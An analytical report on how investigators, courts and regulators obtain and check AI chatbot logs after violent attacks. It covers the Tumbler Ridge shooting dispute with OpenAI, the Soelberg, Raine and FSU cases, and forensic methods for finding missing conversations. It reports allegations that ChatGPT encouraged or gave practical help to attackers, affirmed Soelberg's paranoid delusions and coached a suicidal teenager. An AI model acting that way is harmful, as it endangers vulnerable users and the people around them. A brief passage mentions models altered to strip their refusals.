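| 10 February 2026 | The attack | |
| 15 February | The FBI tells the RCMP that OpenAI has found two accounts | Police know of both accounts |
| By 21 February | The Wall Street Journal reports the June flag and the staff's discussion about alerting police | The public learns of the first account |
| February | British Columbia's privacy commissioner asks OpenAI for information | OpenAI does not provide it |
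| 26 February | OpenAI writes to Canada's AI minister | The government learns of the second account from the company |
| 6 March | The RCMP seeks a production order for material on both accounts | Redactions hide the details from the public |
| 9 March | The first family sues | |
| 29 April | Families file seven suits in California | |
| June | The commissioner opens an investigation | |
| By 13 August | A Canadian court releases redacted police papers | The public learns of the FBI's role |
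| 2 September | People who were at the school file thirty more suits | |
| September | The commissioner orders OpenAI to produce the information. The province sues. Mother Jones publishes its first article on the chats | The public reads extracts, from unnamed sources |
| 27 October | The commissioner's office announces that OpenAI is challenging the order in court | The commissioner still lacks the documents |
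| November | Mother Jones publishes a second article | The public reads further extracts |
| 3 December | A US judge refuses to seal most of the court documents | |
| 8 December | Deadline for filing the documents publicly | |

For eight months OpenAI was the only party that knew about the June flag. Its main account of the flag is a letter from Ann O'Leary, its vice president of global policy, to Evan Solomon, the Canadian minister responsible for AI. O'Leary (2026) wrote that human reviewers considered whether the account had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer it to the police. The company banned the account but "did not identify credible and imminent planning", which was its threshold for a referral. She added that OpenAI had since loosened its criteria and would now refer the same account.

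The plaintiffs describe the same decision differently. The province alleges that the review team recommended a referral to the RCMP and that the company's leaders refused (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). The thirty suits filed in September go further and allege that public relations officials overrode the safety team (MLex, 2026, *OpenAI puts image over safety, new lawsuits contend in Canadian mass shooting*). No court has tested these allegations. They are compatible with most of O'Leary's letter, which does not mention whether anyone disagreed. Reviewers could have wanted to call the police while managers decided that the case fell short of the threshold. The chats can show what the reviewers saw, but only the reviewers' notes and messages, and the written threshold at the time, can show who, if anyone, was overruled and why.

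After the attack, OpenAI contacted the authorities before the press had reported anything. *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026) quotes an RCMP officer confirming the contact. The police papers show that the FBI passed on information about the two accounts five days after the attack. According to O'Leary, OpenAI found the second account after the attacker's name became public and told law enforcement at that point. These reports are consistent, and any delay was short. OpenAI may have gone through the FBI because the emergency exception in the Stored Communications Act covers disclosures to American authorities and does not mention foreign police.

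According to the police application of 6 March, OpenAI at first volunteered only that the two accounts existed and contained relevant information. The police asked for a production order to get the material itself. They also stated that OpenAI was not under investigation, which makes the company a source of evidence about the attacker and gives the RCMP little reason to ask for OpenAI's internal deliberations.

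The public learned of the June flag from a newspaper. The Canadian Press' *Allegations of info before Tumbler Ridge shootings 'disturbing'* (2026) reports that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, responded that police were seeking orders to preserve evidence held by AI and social media companies. Two days later the federal government summoned OpenAI's safety officials, according to The Wire Report's *Solomon summons OpenAI officials over Tumbler Ridge report* (2026). They met on 24 February, and the company's letter followed on the 26th. Political pressure thus got an explanation from OpenAI within days, well before any regulator or civil court had obtained anything, but the letter contains no chats, review notes or filter scores.

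The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that British Columbia's privacy commissioner's office wrote to OpenAI in February to request records about its "policies, practices, and the specific interactions" between its products and the attacker. OpenAI did not comply. The office began a formal investigation in June and issued a binding order in September, which OpenAI then asked the Supreme Court of British Columbia to review. More than eight months after its first request, the office still did not have the documents. Of the bodies in the dispute that have formally demanded the chats, only the office is neither seeking damages nor having to defend its own handling of the attacker. Its inquiry is narrower than the question of whether AI helped. It concerns the use of personal information in ChatGPT's replies, including the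 potential for those replies to influence behaviour.

Victims' families filed civil suits. The parents of a girl whom the attacker critically wounded filed the first (Associated Press, 2026). Seven more followed in San Francisco, with the plaintiffs accusing OpenAI of negligence and of supplying a dangerously defective product (Michigan Public, 2026).

OpenAI wants the California cases dismissed and heard in Canada. MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026) reports its argument that the police officers, mental-health workers, school officials and much of the evidence about what caused the attack are in British Columbia, where a California court cannot compel them. This is a fair point about half of the evidence, but the other half is OpenAI's own records and employees, which a California court can reach far more easily than a Canadian one. American federal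 courts can order people in the United States to produce evidence for foreign cases, but that takes a separate application, which the judge can refuse. Wherever the trial takes place, one side will need help from a court across the border.

The company has a second argument that could end the suits before the plaintiffs get far with discovery. Field (2026) reports in *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* that in November the company told the court it does not share psychotherapists' duty to warn the authorities of a patient's credible threats. A court could accept that argument and dismiss the cases without examining what the reviewers recommended, and the plaintiffs would then lose their power to demand those records.

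Mother Jones published passages from the chatbot logs before any of the legal routes made records public. Its articles, by the journalist Mark Follman, describe a user who discussed violence and weapons with the chatbot at length and sometimes received encouragement or practical replies. CP24, a Canadian news channel, notes that the articles rely on several unnamed sources. Without the complete logs, readers can't tell how typical the published passages are or what the sources left out.

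### The order of 3 December

The plaintiffs' complaints quote from the chats, and the court file includes the full logs as an exhibit. OpenAI asked Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley, of the federal court for the Northern District of California, to keep this material sealed. A party that wants court records sealed must give specific, compelling reasons that outweigh the public's usual access to them. Corley found that OpenAI and Altman had not done so. The leaks to Mother Jones helped to open the court file, because Corley considered a blanket request "particularly inappropriate" given how much of the material the press had already published.

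OpenAI's strongest argument rested on the police investigation. Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the judge the RCMP had raised concerns about early disclosure in the courts of British Columbia. The RCMP did raise such concerns when news organisations sought its warrant applications. It argued that publication could interfere with the investigation, affect an inquest or a possible public inquiry, and inspire copycats, according to Western Standard's *Heavily redacted Tumbler Ridge documents leave response timelines, footage and online activity*. The details of the two ChatGPT accounts are blacked out in the released papers.

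But the RCMP knew of OpenAI's request in California and took no position on it. Corley gave weight to the fact that no Canadian authority had asked her to seal anything. A foreign police force might stay out of an American lawsuit for diplomatic or practical reasons, so the RCMP's silence does not prove that it was content with the chats being disclosed. Still, it had argued for secrecy in Canada when it wanted it, and could easily have sent the court a short letter. The investigation was also well advanced. According to CTV News, Eby had told reporters months earlier, before the province sued, that it was nearly complete.

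The privacy argument failed because it lacked detail and had no support from British Columbia. Corley called OpenAI's reference to the province's privacy law "vague". Although the sealing requests had been pending for more than a month, no person or organisation in the province had claimed a privacy interest, and the provincial government opposed sealing. Relying on the absence of claims works less well for relatives and friends who appear in the chats, since they may not know that they do and cannot object to a document they have never seen.

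OpenAI's remaining ground was the Stored Communications Act, and Corley found that the company had not shown that the Act applied.

She did allow some redactions, which the plaintiffs had proposed, covering operational guidance on explosives and other weapons and a name in one paragraph of the province's complaint. The plaintiffs also asked her to withhold what they called potential minor sexual content. She refused, because a central issue in the cases is how ChatGPT responded to a user who identified herself as a minor struggling with her mental health. Dow Jones, which publishes the Wall Street Journal, had asked to join the case to argue for unsealing, and Corley dismissed that request as moot.

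The documents were still sealed when CP24 reported the order on 5 December. Versions of the complaints with only the permitted redactions are due by 8 December, but the full logs may take longer. According to Infobae, the parties have seven days to discuss which parts of the logs to redact and must file a joint motion fourteen days after that. CP24 instead reports a meeting within fourteen days about how to file the weapons conversations under seal. If Infobae is right, the public will see the passages the plaintiffs chose to quote before it sees the conversations around them.

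### Does the Stored Communications Act cover a chatbot?

Corley left open whether the Act applies to ChatGPT or to communications on the second account. Global News quotes her as saying the defendants "have not shown" that it does. OpenAI had to make that case because it was the party asking for secrecy, and a judge who hears fuller arguments could still decide that the Act applies.

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 covers two kinds of service, and ChatGPT doesn't clearly fit either. An "electronic communication service" lets its users send or receive messages. ChatGPT appears to fit, except that no other person receives the user's messages. The Act allows disclosure with a recipient's consent, so if OpenAI counts as the recipient, it can give that consent. A "remote computing service" stores or processes data for the public, which also seems to describe ChatGPT. But the Act protects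 the contents held by such a service only if the provider has no authority to access them for purposes beyond storage and processing. OpenAI's staff read flagged chats to enforce its rules, and the company may train its models on many consumer conversations. Both practices make it harder to claim that protection.

The second account raises a further problem because the Act defines a "user" of a communication service as someone the provider has authorised to use it. OpenAI had banned the attacker in June 2025, and she returned using the second account without its knowledge. It is odd for a company to claim that someone it had banned was an authorised user, which may be why Corley mentioned the second account separately.

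Whether the Act covers chatbots affects nearly every route to the records. If it does, police need a warrant for the chats, and families generally can't get them from the provider with a civil subpoena, because American courts have mostly found that the Act makes no exception for civil subpoenas. The families would need consent from someone with authority over the attacker's estate. If the Act does not apply, a provider could not cite it to refuse a family, a province or an independent examiner. But police preservation letters would also lose their legal force, so a narrow reading that helps plaintiffs in this case could hurt plaintiffs in a later one, if the provider ignores a police letter and deletes the chats. Users would also lose a statutory protection against disclosure to the government. The Constitution's limits on searches might fill some of that gap, but courts would have to decide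 how much.

### Privacy, or the defence of a lawsuit?

OpenAI's supporters can argue that its position has been consistent. The company told the police about both accounts within days and let them decide what to release. It holds the private conversations of hundreds of millions of people, and if it gave a dead user's chats to any government that asked, other users would have reason to worry about theirs. Some of the material is also dangerous to publish. On this view, OpenAI was right to make governments go through the courts to get the chats.

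OpenAI's critics can point out that each refusal also helped a company facing dozens of lawsuits. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said in September that OpenAI had refused the government's request for the chats. "We should all be asking them why," she told reporters. OpenAI replied with a general statement that it remained committed to working with governments and law enforcement.

The early disclosure to the police fits either view. It was responsible, but the RCMP had also seized the attacker's phone and two laptops, so the second account might well have come to light anyway. The company's refusal to give documents to the province is also weak evidence, because few companies volunteer them to a government that is preparing to sue.

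OpenAI's resistance to the privacy commissioner is harder to explain as concern for privacy, since a privacy regulator working in confidence is about as safe a reader as the company could find. OpenAI may have legal objections to the order's scope or to the commissioner's authority over it, and it is entitled to have a court consider them. The sealing request is better evidence of OpenAI's motives, because the plaintiffs had proposed narrow redactions that dealt with the dangerous content. OpenAI could have supported those and asked for bystanders' names to be redacted too. Instead, it asked for the logs to stay entirely secret, partly on behalf of Canadian authorities that had not requested this. By the autumn, its conduct looked more like a defendant's than a privacy guardian's. That does not mean the chats or the staff notes are worse than OpenAI has admitted, because a defendant with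 a good case would also try to keep its files from its opponents.

The province has its own interests. In July it hired lawyers in Vancouver and California to pursue OpenAI (B.C. government, 2026), and Sharma later promised to work closely with the families who were suing (B.C. government, 2026). Officials have said that any money the province wins will support the town, including a new school. If OpenAI had handed over the chats in response to Sharma's request, the province, its legal opponent, would have been the first outside party after the police to read them.

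The province's complaint also depends on evidence that OpenAI does not have. The province states that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy", but that depends on how officers would have responded. They already knew the household, and had seized guns from the home and returned them after the owner went to court, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge documents reveal school shooter was 'obsessed' with guns*. A warning from OpenAI might have given them a new reason to act, or they might have only noted it. Most details of those earlier dealings are blacked out in the released police papers, as are the times at which officers reached the scene.

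## Checking that the provider's records are complete

A chat log can be misleading even if every message in it is genuine, because a reader can't see what is missing. The provider may know what it left out and why, but everyone else has to work that out from other evidence.

| What is missing | How it can happen without deceit | What a reader might wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Days or weeks | The user deleted chats, the provider suspended the account, or a system failed | The attacker lost interest for a while |
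| A whole account | The provider searched under one email address | The attacker asked little, or nothing dangerous |
| Replies | The transcript includes only the last version of an exchange | The system refused, or helped, at the first request |
| Safety-filter data | The request asked only for "chats" | Nobody at the provider noticed anything |
| Conversations that a search did not match | The attacker used slang, another language or a photograph | The attacker never raised the subject |

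Missing replies are easy to overlook. ChatGPT lets a user edit a message or ask for a new reply, and each attempt starts a separate branch of the conversation. A plain transcript usually follows one branch. If an attacker got four refusals and then an answer, the transcript may contain only the answer, and a reader would not see that the attacker kept trying or that the safeguards worked four times.

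A chat log can be misleading without the safety-filter data, even if it is otherwise complete. Edelson PC (2026), a law firm that represents families in seven of the Tumbler Ridge suits, alleges that in a separate stalking case OpenAI's safety system flagged a user for "mass casualty weapons" and a human reviewer then restored his account. The chat log alone would show a suspension like that only as a few days without messages.

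### The Soelberg and Raine chats

On 5 August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Connecticut. Her estate sued OpenAI that December, alleging that ChatGPT had fed his delusion that she was spying on him. *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’* (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) reports that, according to the estate, OpenAI declined to give it the full history of the chats. In a statement to the reporters, OpenAI called the case heartbreaking, said it would review the filings and described its work on recognising users in distress, but gave no reason for the alleged refusal.

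The chats that outsiders have seen come from hours of YouTube videos in which Soelberg scrolled through his conversations. In them, the chatbot tells him that he is not mentally ill and agrees that people are conspiring against him. Collins and colleagues found no specific conversation in the public material about killing his mother or himself, but he chose what to film, so this is little evidence about the rest. When his own estate sued OpenAI on 29 December, the estate's lawyers were still looking for transcripts from the days before the killing, according to Legal Newsline's *Murderer's estate blames talks with ChatGPT for his crime*. Those chats could contain encouragement, an attempt to calm him, or nothing about his mother.

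The two estates have different claims to the records. Adams never used ChatGPT, so her estate is asking for someone else's conversations, and a privacy objection to its request has some merit. The objection is much weaker against Soelberg's estate because that estate represents the user.

Both suits are going ahead. The California state court combined the Adams case with a dozen others against OpenAI. On 13 April 2026 a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, refused to dismiss or pause the suit by Soelberg's estate, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. OpenAI had argued that the state case made the federal one redundant. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Defend Federal Suit Over ChatGPT-Linked Deaths* (2026) reports that Seeborg saw substantial doubt that the state case would resolve the federal one. He did not rule on what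 ChatGPT contributed to the deaths.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had coached him. In a court filing that November, OpenAI said a "full reading of his chat history" showed that ChatGPT had not caused his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it.

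A count of 100 referrals means little without the total number of replies about suicide. A chatbot that made 100 referrals in 200 such replies would be very different from one that made 100 in several thousand. Even with both numbers, an opponent would need the full history to see what the chatbot wrote in the other replies and check the claim.

The two cases show that OpenAI can assemble a dead user's whole history, and that it will rely on one in court when it thinks the history supports its defence. They do not prove selective disclosure, because the cases differ in other ways. Raine's parents were suing over their own son's conversations, and their complaint already described what the chatbot had told him, so OpenAI had to respond to the contents. The Adams estate was asking for a third person's chats and had not yet sued when OpenAI declined. A cautious lawyer might have refused that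 request without reading the messages. Better evidence of selective disclosure would be a pattern across many cases in which OpenAI released the histories that helped it and resisted releasing those that did not. The withheld Soelberg chats, if a court obtains them, would provide only one case towards testing for that pattern.

The rule of completeness is a partial remedy in American courts. When one side puts part of a record in evidence, the other can generally introduce whatever else a fair reading requires, but the rule only helps an opponent who knows the rest of the record exists.

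### The dispute over 20 million chats

In the copyright case, after the news publishers had accepted a sample of 20 million chats, OpenAI proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the matches. In a letter to Wang, OpenAI (2025) described a search based mainly on n-gram matching, which looks for runs of consecutive words that two texts share. This method is good at finding chatbot replies that copy a newspaper article word for word, but it would tend to miss close paraphrases and replies that made it unnecessary to read the article.

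OpenAI had real arguments for searching first. The publishers' own expert had estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of the 20 million sampled conversations, or between 200 and 1,200, contained relevant replies. Nearly all the others belonged to people with no connection to the case, and OpenAI argued that no court would make Google produce millions of irrelevant Gmail messages. The company was removing identifying details, but it warned that this process was not designed to remove medical details, financial information or confidential source code. It also pointed out that the publishers had resisted handing over 82,150 of their own ChatGPT logs because they considered it too burdensome.

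Wang had already ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample on 7 November. She wrote that the company had failed to explain why removing users' identities, together with the court's existing protective order, would not protect their privacy enough. She also cited a music publishers' case against Anthropic in which the judge had ordered Anthropic to produce an entire sample of 5 million records. OpenAI answered that Anthropic had volunteered that sample unfiltered, so the judge never had to decide whether filtering was acceptable. If so, the precedent was weaker than Wang's order suggests, though it does show that another provider was willing to hand over an unfiltered sample.

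Belanger (2026) reports in *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs* that Judge Stein accepted Magistrate Judge Wang's view that chats with no copied articles could still be relevant, and pointed out that OpenAI had cited no case requiring a court to choose the method that least burdens privacy. Lee notes that Stein also rejected a comparison with wiretapped telephone calls because ChatGPT users "voluntarily submitted their communications".

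Stein was reviewing rulings by another judge, Wang, and asked only whether they were clearly wrong. He found them "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", as quoted in ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. He did not hold that a provider may never run its own search, and another judge could allow one on different facts.

Even the whole sample had gaps. The law firm Anderson Kill points out that the sample excluded temporary and deleted chats, where the publishers expect to find people using ChatGPT to get round paywalls. Belanger reports that the publishers also allege that about a third of user conversations from the month after the lawsuit began were gone, and that there were two spikes of mass deletion, which OpenAI attributed to technical issues. They also say OpenAI preserved chats from the accounts named in their complaints, which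 could help its defence, while letting other users' chats disappear. If so, even entirely genuine logs would make it look as though only the publishers had ever got ChatGPT to reproduce articles.

In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs, which came from two separate pools, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026). Whitford and Rubenfeld's *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (2026) describes these conversations as "recently discovered", although the lawsuit was by then more than two years old. According to Bloomberg Law, they dated from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles. Replies from before the filter are some of the best evidence of what ChatGPT did without it. After an attack,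 the equivalent would be conversations from before the provider tightened a safeguard, and an investigator who accepted the first delivery as complete might never see them.

Checking at this level is expensive. The New York Times has spent more than $28 million on its litigation against AI companies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI faces sanctions bid* (2026). Few bereaved families could spend anything close to that. The main question in the case, whether OpenAI's copying was lawful under fair use, as OpenAI claims, was still awaiting a ruling in November, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

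### Who should design the search

When one side controls the search tools, the index and the rules for what counts as a match, the other side cannot check that the results are complete or test a different theory. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) makes this point about the copyright order and notes that an offer to "run the search and give you results" can look like an attempt to shift control. So the person testing the provider's account should design the search and be able to examine what it leaves out. The provider's engineers can still run it, since they know the systems.

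In most attack investigations the rule is easy to apply, because one person's chats rarely need a search. An attacker might have had a few hundred or a few thousand conversations, which a small team can read in full. Reading everything is also the only reliable way to find a conversation about a poison in which the attacker never named it. The publishers' terms of access, which let them search the whole sample but not copy or print anything that is not directly relevant, are a useful model.

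Some questions require a search across many users, such as whether the attacker had other accounts. An examiner can test such a search by checking whether it finds conversations already recovered from the attacker's devices, and by reading a random sample of the conversations it discarded. If a sample of 300 contains nothing relevant, the examiner can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the discarded conversations are relevant (a common rule of thumb is to divide three by the sample size). That is reassuring if the search discarded 2,000 conversations, because at most about 20 would be relevant, but if it discarded 20 million, as many as 200,000 could be.

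### Checking a production step by step

The checks below start with what an examiner can do alone and end with what only the provider can answer.

1. Compare the provider's records with whatever police recovered from the attacker's phones and computers, and with any data export the attacker made. ChatGPT lets users download a copy of their own chats. An old export is especially useful for finding material that disappeared after its date, but it comes from the provider's own database, so it will also lack anything the user had deleted earlier.

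2. Look for gaps in time. Suppose an attacker had 400 conversations in 100 days, an average of four a day. If they fell at random, about two of the hundred days would be blank by chance, but five particular days in a row would be blank only about twice in a billion tries. People do not use chatbots at random, so a gap of five days proves nothing by itself. The attacker may have been travelling, suspended or using another account. It does give the examiner a specific question to put to the provider.

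3. Look for gaps in numbering. Many systems give conversations random identifiers, and then no number is visibly missing. The links between messages can help instead. In ChatGPT's export files, each message carries its own identifier and that of the message before it, so removing one from the middle leaves a link that leads nowhere. The same links reveal the branches that a plain transcript omits. If the provider replaced the identifiers to protect privacy, the examiner needs the key that connects new to old.

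4. Verify the digital fingerprints. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short string calculated from a file, and changing one character of the file changes the string. A match shows that nobody has altered the file since the provider calculated the fingerprint. It reveals nothing about a file that the provider left off the list, so the examiner also needs a full list from the day of preservation. A stronger method is a hash chain, in which each fingerprint also covers the previous one, so that removing an entry breaks every later link. Even then, a provider could recalculate the whole chain unless an outsider holds an earlier copy.

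5. Search for linked accounts and other providers. Payment cards, phone numbers and device identifiers can connect accounts under different names, such as the second account at Tumbler Ridge. Browser histories and bank statements may point to other companies' chatbots. Edelson PC has also sued Google over its Gemini chatbot, alleging that it led a man to attempt a mass-casualty attack near Miami's airport, so a request sent only to OpenAI would miss a case like that one. If the attacker ran a downloadable model on a personal computer, there may be no provider with chats to produce, and the device is the only source.

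6. Obtain a sworn description of the search. It should name the systems and accounts that staff searched, the dates and terms they used, what they excluded, and how many records they found at each stage. It should also list what they know once existed and can no longer find. The person who signs it should have done the work or supervised it.

The copyright case shows why the last step needs someone to ask follow-up questions. American rules let a party question a company through a witness whom the company picks and must prepare. OpenAI chose an employee, Vinnie Monaco, and Wang found that he was "not sufficiently or properly prepared". Crane-Newman, who writes for the New York Daily News, one of the plaintiffs, reports in *Newspaper groups seek ‘serious sanctions’ against OpenAI* that Monaco was OpenAI's designated authority on Project Giraffe, an internal effort to stop its models from reproducing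 protected works. He had to testify again in April 2026, and without that second session the publishers would have had only his first answers. They rely on the second testimony in their motion for sanctions. OpenAI calls their allegations "blatantly false".

### Estimating how much is missing

If the records on the attacker's devices do not match those the provider produced, an examiner can estimate how many are missing by capture–recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals. To count the fish in a lake, ecologists catch some, mark them and put them back, then estimate the total from the share of marked fish in a second catch. Here the records from the devices are one catch and those from the provider are the other.

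In this invented example, police recover 120 conversations from an attacker's devices. The provider produces 400, and 90 conversations appear in both sets. The production therefore contains 90 of the 120 conversations on the devices, or 75%. If it contains the same share of all the attacker's conversations, the estimated total is:

120 × 400 / 90 ≈ 533

About 133 conversations, a quarter of the total, are missing from the production. The examiner has 30 of these from the devices. The other 103 or so are in neither set, and their existence is only inferred. Allowing for chance, the total is probably between about 485 and 580, so roughly 18% to 31% would be missing.

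The formula assumes independence, meaning that a conversation found on the devices is as likely as any other to appear in the provider's production. An attacker who hides evidence will break this assumption. Suppose the attacker also deleted 200 conversations from the account and wiped them from the devices. The three counts stay at 120, 400 and 90, so the estimate is still 533, but the true total is now about 733 and the production lacks 45% of it. Deleting conversations from both places makes the provider's records look more complete than they are, and an attacker is most likely to do this to the conversations that matter most.

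The estimate can also be too high. If the attacker bought the laptop a month before the attack, and the provider's production is poor for that month but good for earlier ones, the overlap will be unusually small, which raises the estimate. Poor matching can also raise it. If the examiner counts two fragments of one conversation on the laptop as separate conversations, one of them may appear to be missing from the production.

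Splitting the conversations by subject can reveal a problem that isn't visible in the overall figure. The table splits the same invented counts into conversations about weapons and all others.

| Subject | On the devices | From the provider | In both | Estimated total | Estimated share missing from the production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 20 | 12 | 5 | 48 | 75% |
| Everything else | 100 | 388 | 85 | 456 | 15% |

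An estimated quarter of all conversations are missing from the log, but separating out the weapons conversations suggests that three quarters of those are missing. That second estimate rests on an overlap of only five, so the true share could be quite different. The pattern does not show who removed them. The attacker had the stronger reason to delete those chats, but the provider may have purged them on its normal schedule.

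Safety-filter data can reveal missing conversations, whether the user or the provider deleted them. If the provider's filter scores every message as it arrives and stores the scores separately, a chat's scores may remain after the user deletes the chat. For example, if the scores cover 733 conversation identifiers and the provider has handed over 400 conversations, the examiner can identify the 333 missing ones without having to estimate how many there are. Because the scores also come from the provider, the examiner should ask for the original table with its fingerprints, not a total calculated by the company.

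## Examining evidence held by police and prosecutors

Most checks on a provider's records compare them with other evidence, usually the contents of the attacker's phone or computer, which police hold. Anyone who relies on the comparison trusts officers to have copied everything, altered nothing and passed on what they found, including evidence that does not help their case.

### Copying a seized device

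An examiner first cuts the device off from every network, usually by putting it in a bag that blocks radio signals, because a connected phone can receive a command to erase itself. If someone with the attacker's password deletes a chatbot conversation from another computer, the app on the phone may also delete its copy the next time it connects.

Examiners also try to keep a phone charged and running. Once the owner has unlocked it, a phone keeps some decryption keys in memory until it restarts, which makes it far easier for specialists to get into. Recent iPhones restart by themselves if nobody unlocks them for about three days, so a delay over a long weekend can leave examiners unable to read the contents.

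With an older computer, the examiner connects the drive through a write blocker, which allows the drive to be read but not changed, and makes a bit-for-bit copy. The copy includes the space that the computer treats as empty, where deleted files may remain. The examiner then calculates a digital fingerprint of both the drive and the copy, and if they match, does all further work on the copy.

The process is rarely this simple on modern devices. Phones encrypt their storage, which makes a raw copy unreadable, so examiners use specialised software to extract files through the phone's own operating system. The phone keeps writing to its storage during extraction, so two extractions an hour apart will differ even if nobody has tampered with it. The fingerprint can therefore reveal later changes to the extracted files, but not to the phone itself. Most recent laptops have solid-state drives, which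 clear deleted data automatically, so examiners recover deleted chats from them less often than from old hard disks.

A digital fingerprint made when a phone is copied can't show whether its data changed between seizure and copying. If an officer scrolled through the chats at the scene, the phone's usage records may show it, and the chain-of-custody record should. A gap in the custody record leaves the police unable to rule out tampering, though it doesn't prove that any occurred.

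### What remains of an AI conversation

| Trace on the device | What it can show | Its weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Files stored by a chatbot's app | The text of some conversations | May include only those that the user opened on that device |
| Browser history | That a conversation took place, when, and often its title | Seldom includes the text |
| Browser cache | Fragments of messages and images | Ordinary use soon overwrites it |
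| Screenshots, copied text, downloads | Which replies the user thought worth keeping | Omits whatever the user did not save |
| Records of unlocking and app use | Who was probably using the device, and when | Reveals nothing about the contents |
| Backups and exported histories | Conversations that the user later deleted | Stops at the date of the backup |

When someone uses ChatGPT in a browser, most of the text stays on OpenAI's servers. But each conversation has its own web address, which contains an identifier, and the browser history may list that address. If it does, and the records the provider handed over include no conversation with that identifier, the examiner has found a missing conversation, even without its text.

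Devices also contain evidence that the provider doesn't have. An account record cannot show who was typing, but a fingerprint unlock a minute before a message is good evidence of who was. Screenshots can help show whether the attacker acted on a reply. Someone who saved an answer and opened it again in a workshop two weeks later was probably using it.

### Models that run on the attacker's own computer

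Anyone can download some AI models and run them offline. If the attacker used one, no provider has chat logs, account records or safety-filter data, and the police hold the only records. The method of estimating missing records from two overlapping sets then fails because there is only one set. If police say the computer contained nothing relevant, outsiders have almost no way to check.

How much of a conversation remains on the computer depends on the software. Some programs save every conversation as an ordinary file, some keep only what the user typed, and some save nothing, so the conversation may exist only in memory until someone switches the computer off. Ordinary files are easy to read but easy to edit, and there is no copy on a company's server to check them against.

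The examiner is better off in one respect than with a commercial chatbot, because the model is on the disk. Comparing its fingerprint with the developer's published one can identify the exact version. A mismatch could mean that someone modified the model to remove its refusals. The examiner can then put the attacker's questions to the same model with the same settings. Most programs add some randomness to the replies, so the examiner may get a refusal where the attacker got an answer. Running each question a hundred times and reporting how often the model refused would be more informative than a single attempt.

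Police need to act early to avoid leaving the evidence with a single custodian. On the day of the seizure, they can make a second copy, record its cryptographic hash and lodge it with a court or an independent laboratory. They should also look for a rented server, because the largest downloadable models need far more computing power than most people have at home. The hosting company would have payment records and perhaps the server's disk.

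### The Florida State University messages

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people and injured six at Florida State University in Tallahassee. Prosecutors charged Phoenix Ikner, a 20-year-old student there, with murder and attempted murder, and he has pleaded not guilty. The case is a good guide to what happens when the state has the chat log, because police, prosecutors, reporters and defence lawyers would handle the records of a chemical attack in much the same way. We can learn little from it about how much AI would help someone carry out a biological or chemical attack.

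In April 2026 the office of Jack Campbell, the local state attorney, gave reporters Ikner's ChatGPT history. WLRN's *Alleged FSU shooter consulted ChatGPT on when to attack* reports more than 13,000 messages going back to March 2024. Mother Jones reports more than 6,600 from Ikner alone. The two counts are consistent if WLRN's includes a ChatGPT reply to each of his messages. Campbell would not discuss the evidence before trial.

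Florida law probably explains both Campbell's silence and the release of the log, though the two look inconsistent. WKMG obtained the log through a public records request (*FSU shooting suspect used ChatGPT to help plan fatal attack*, 2026). Documents that Florida prosecutors give to a defendant generally become public records, with some exceptions, and defendants can choose whether to take part in this exchange of evidence. Ikner's lawyers first opted out and then changed their minds, WFSU reported in July 2025. The press may therefore have obtained the log because of the defence's decision, so its release is weak evidence that Campbell wanted to argue his case in the press.

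Publishing the chat log exposed intimate material about people who had nothing to do with the shooting, and future jurors can read all of it before they hear any evidence. In WTXL's *ChatGPT records give insight into mind of alleged gunman*, Campbell compared examining a person's chats to looking through their diary, which he called "very invasive", and said that investigators use warrants and subpoenas to do it. Those procedures restrict the police, but they don't limit who can read the records after their release.

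Access to the full log also lets outsiders check the prosecution's selection. Court filings show more than 200 AI messages in evidence, according to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026). That is about 1.5% of the log. A selection that small can be fair, since much of the rest concerns homework, exercise, clothes and video games, but it can also leave out a great deal. Mark Follman of Mother Jones, who read all of Ikner's messages and the replies he thought relevant, found dozens of conversations about loneliness, extremist violence or suicide, and occasions when the chatbot suggested crisis lines and other support. In the last three hours Ikner asked 19 questions about firearms or mass shootings. These are the best evidence of what he was preparing to do, but a reader who saw only them would know nothing about the year of earlier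 replies, including some that discouraged violence and others that Follman considers disturbing.

Ikner sent his last message about three minutes before the shooting began. Mother Jones reports the time as 11:53 and WLRN as 11:54, which may be only a difference in rounding. When the interval is this short, an examiner has to check the clocks, because an uncorrected error could make a chatbot reply sent before the attack appear to come after it. Companies often store times in Coordinated Universal Time, which is four hours ahead of Tallahassee in April, and the clocks on security cameras drift.

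The 13,000 messages do not show what OpenAI noticed. According to Mother Jones, the company has not said whether its automated system ever flagged the account.

### Florida as prosecutor, investigator and plaintiff

Campbell is a local prosecutor, and James Uthmeier, the attorney general, is a separate official with his own prosecutors. Between them, they have involved the state in three proceedings where the same messages are relevant.

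| Proceeding | Who runs it | What the state would like the messages to show |
|---|---|---|
| Murder case against Ikner | Campbell's office | That he planned the attack and deserves to die for it |
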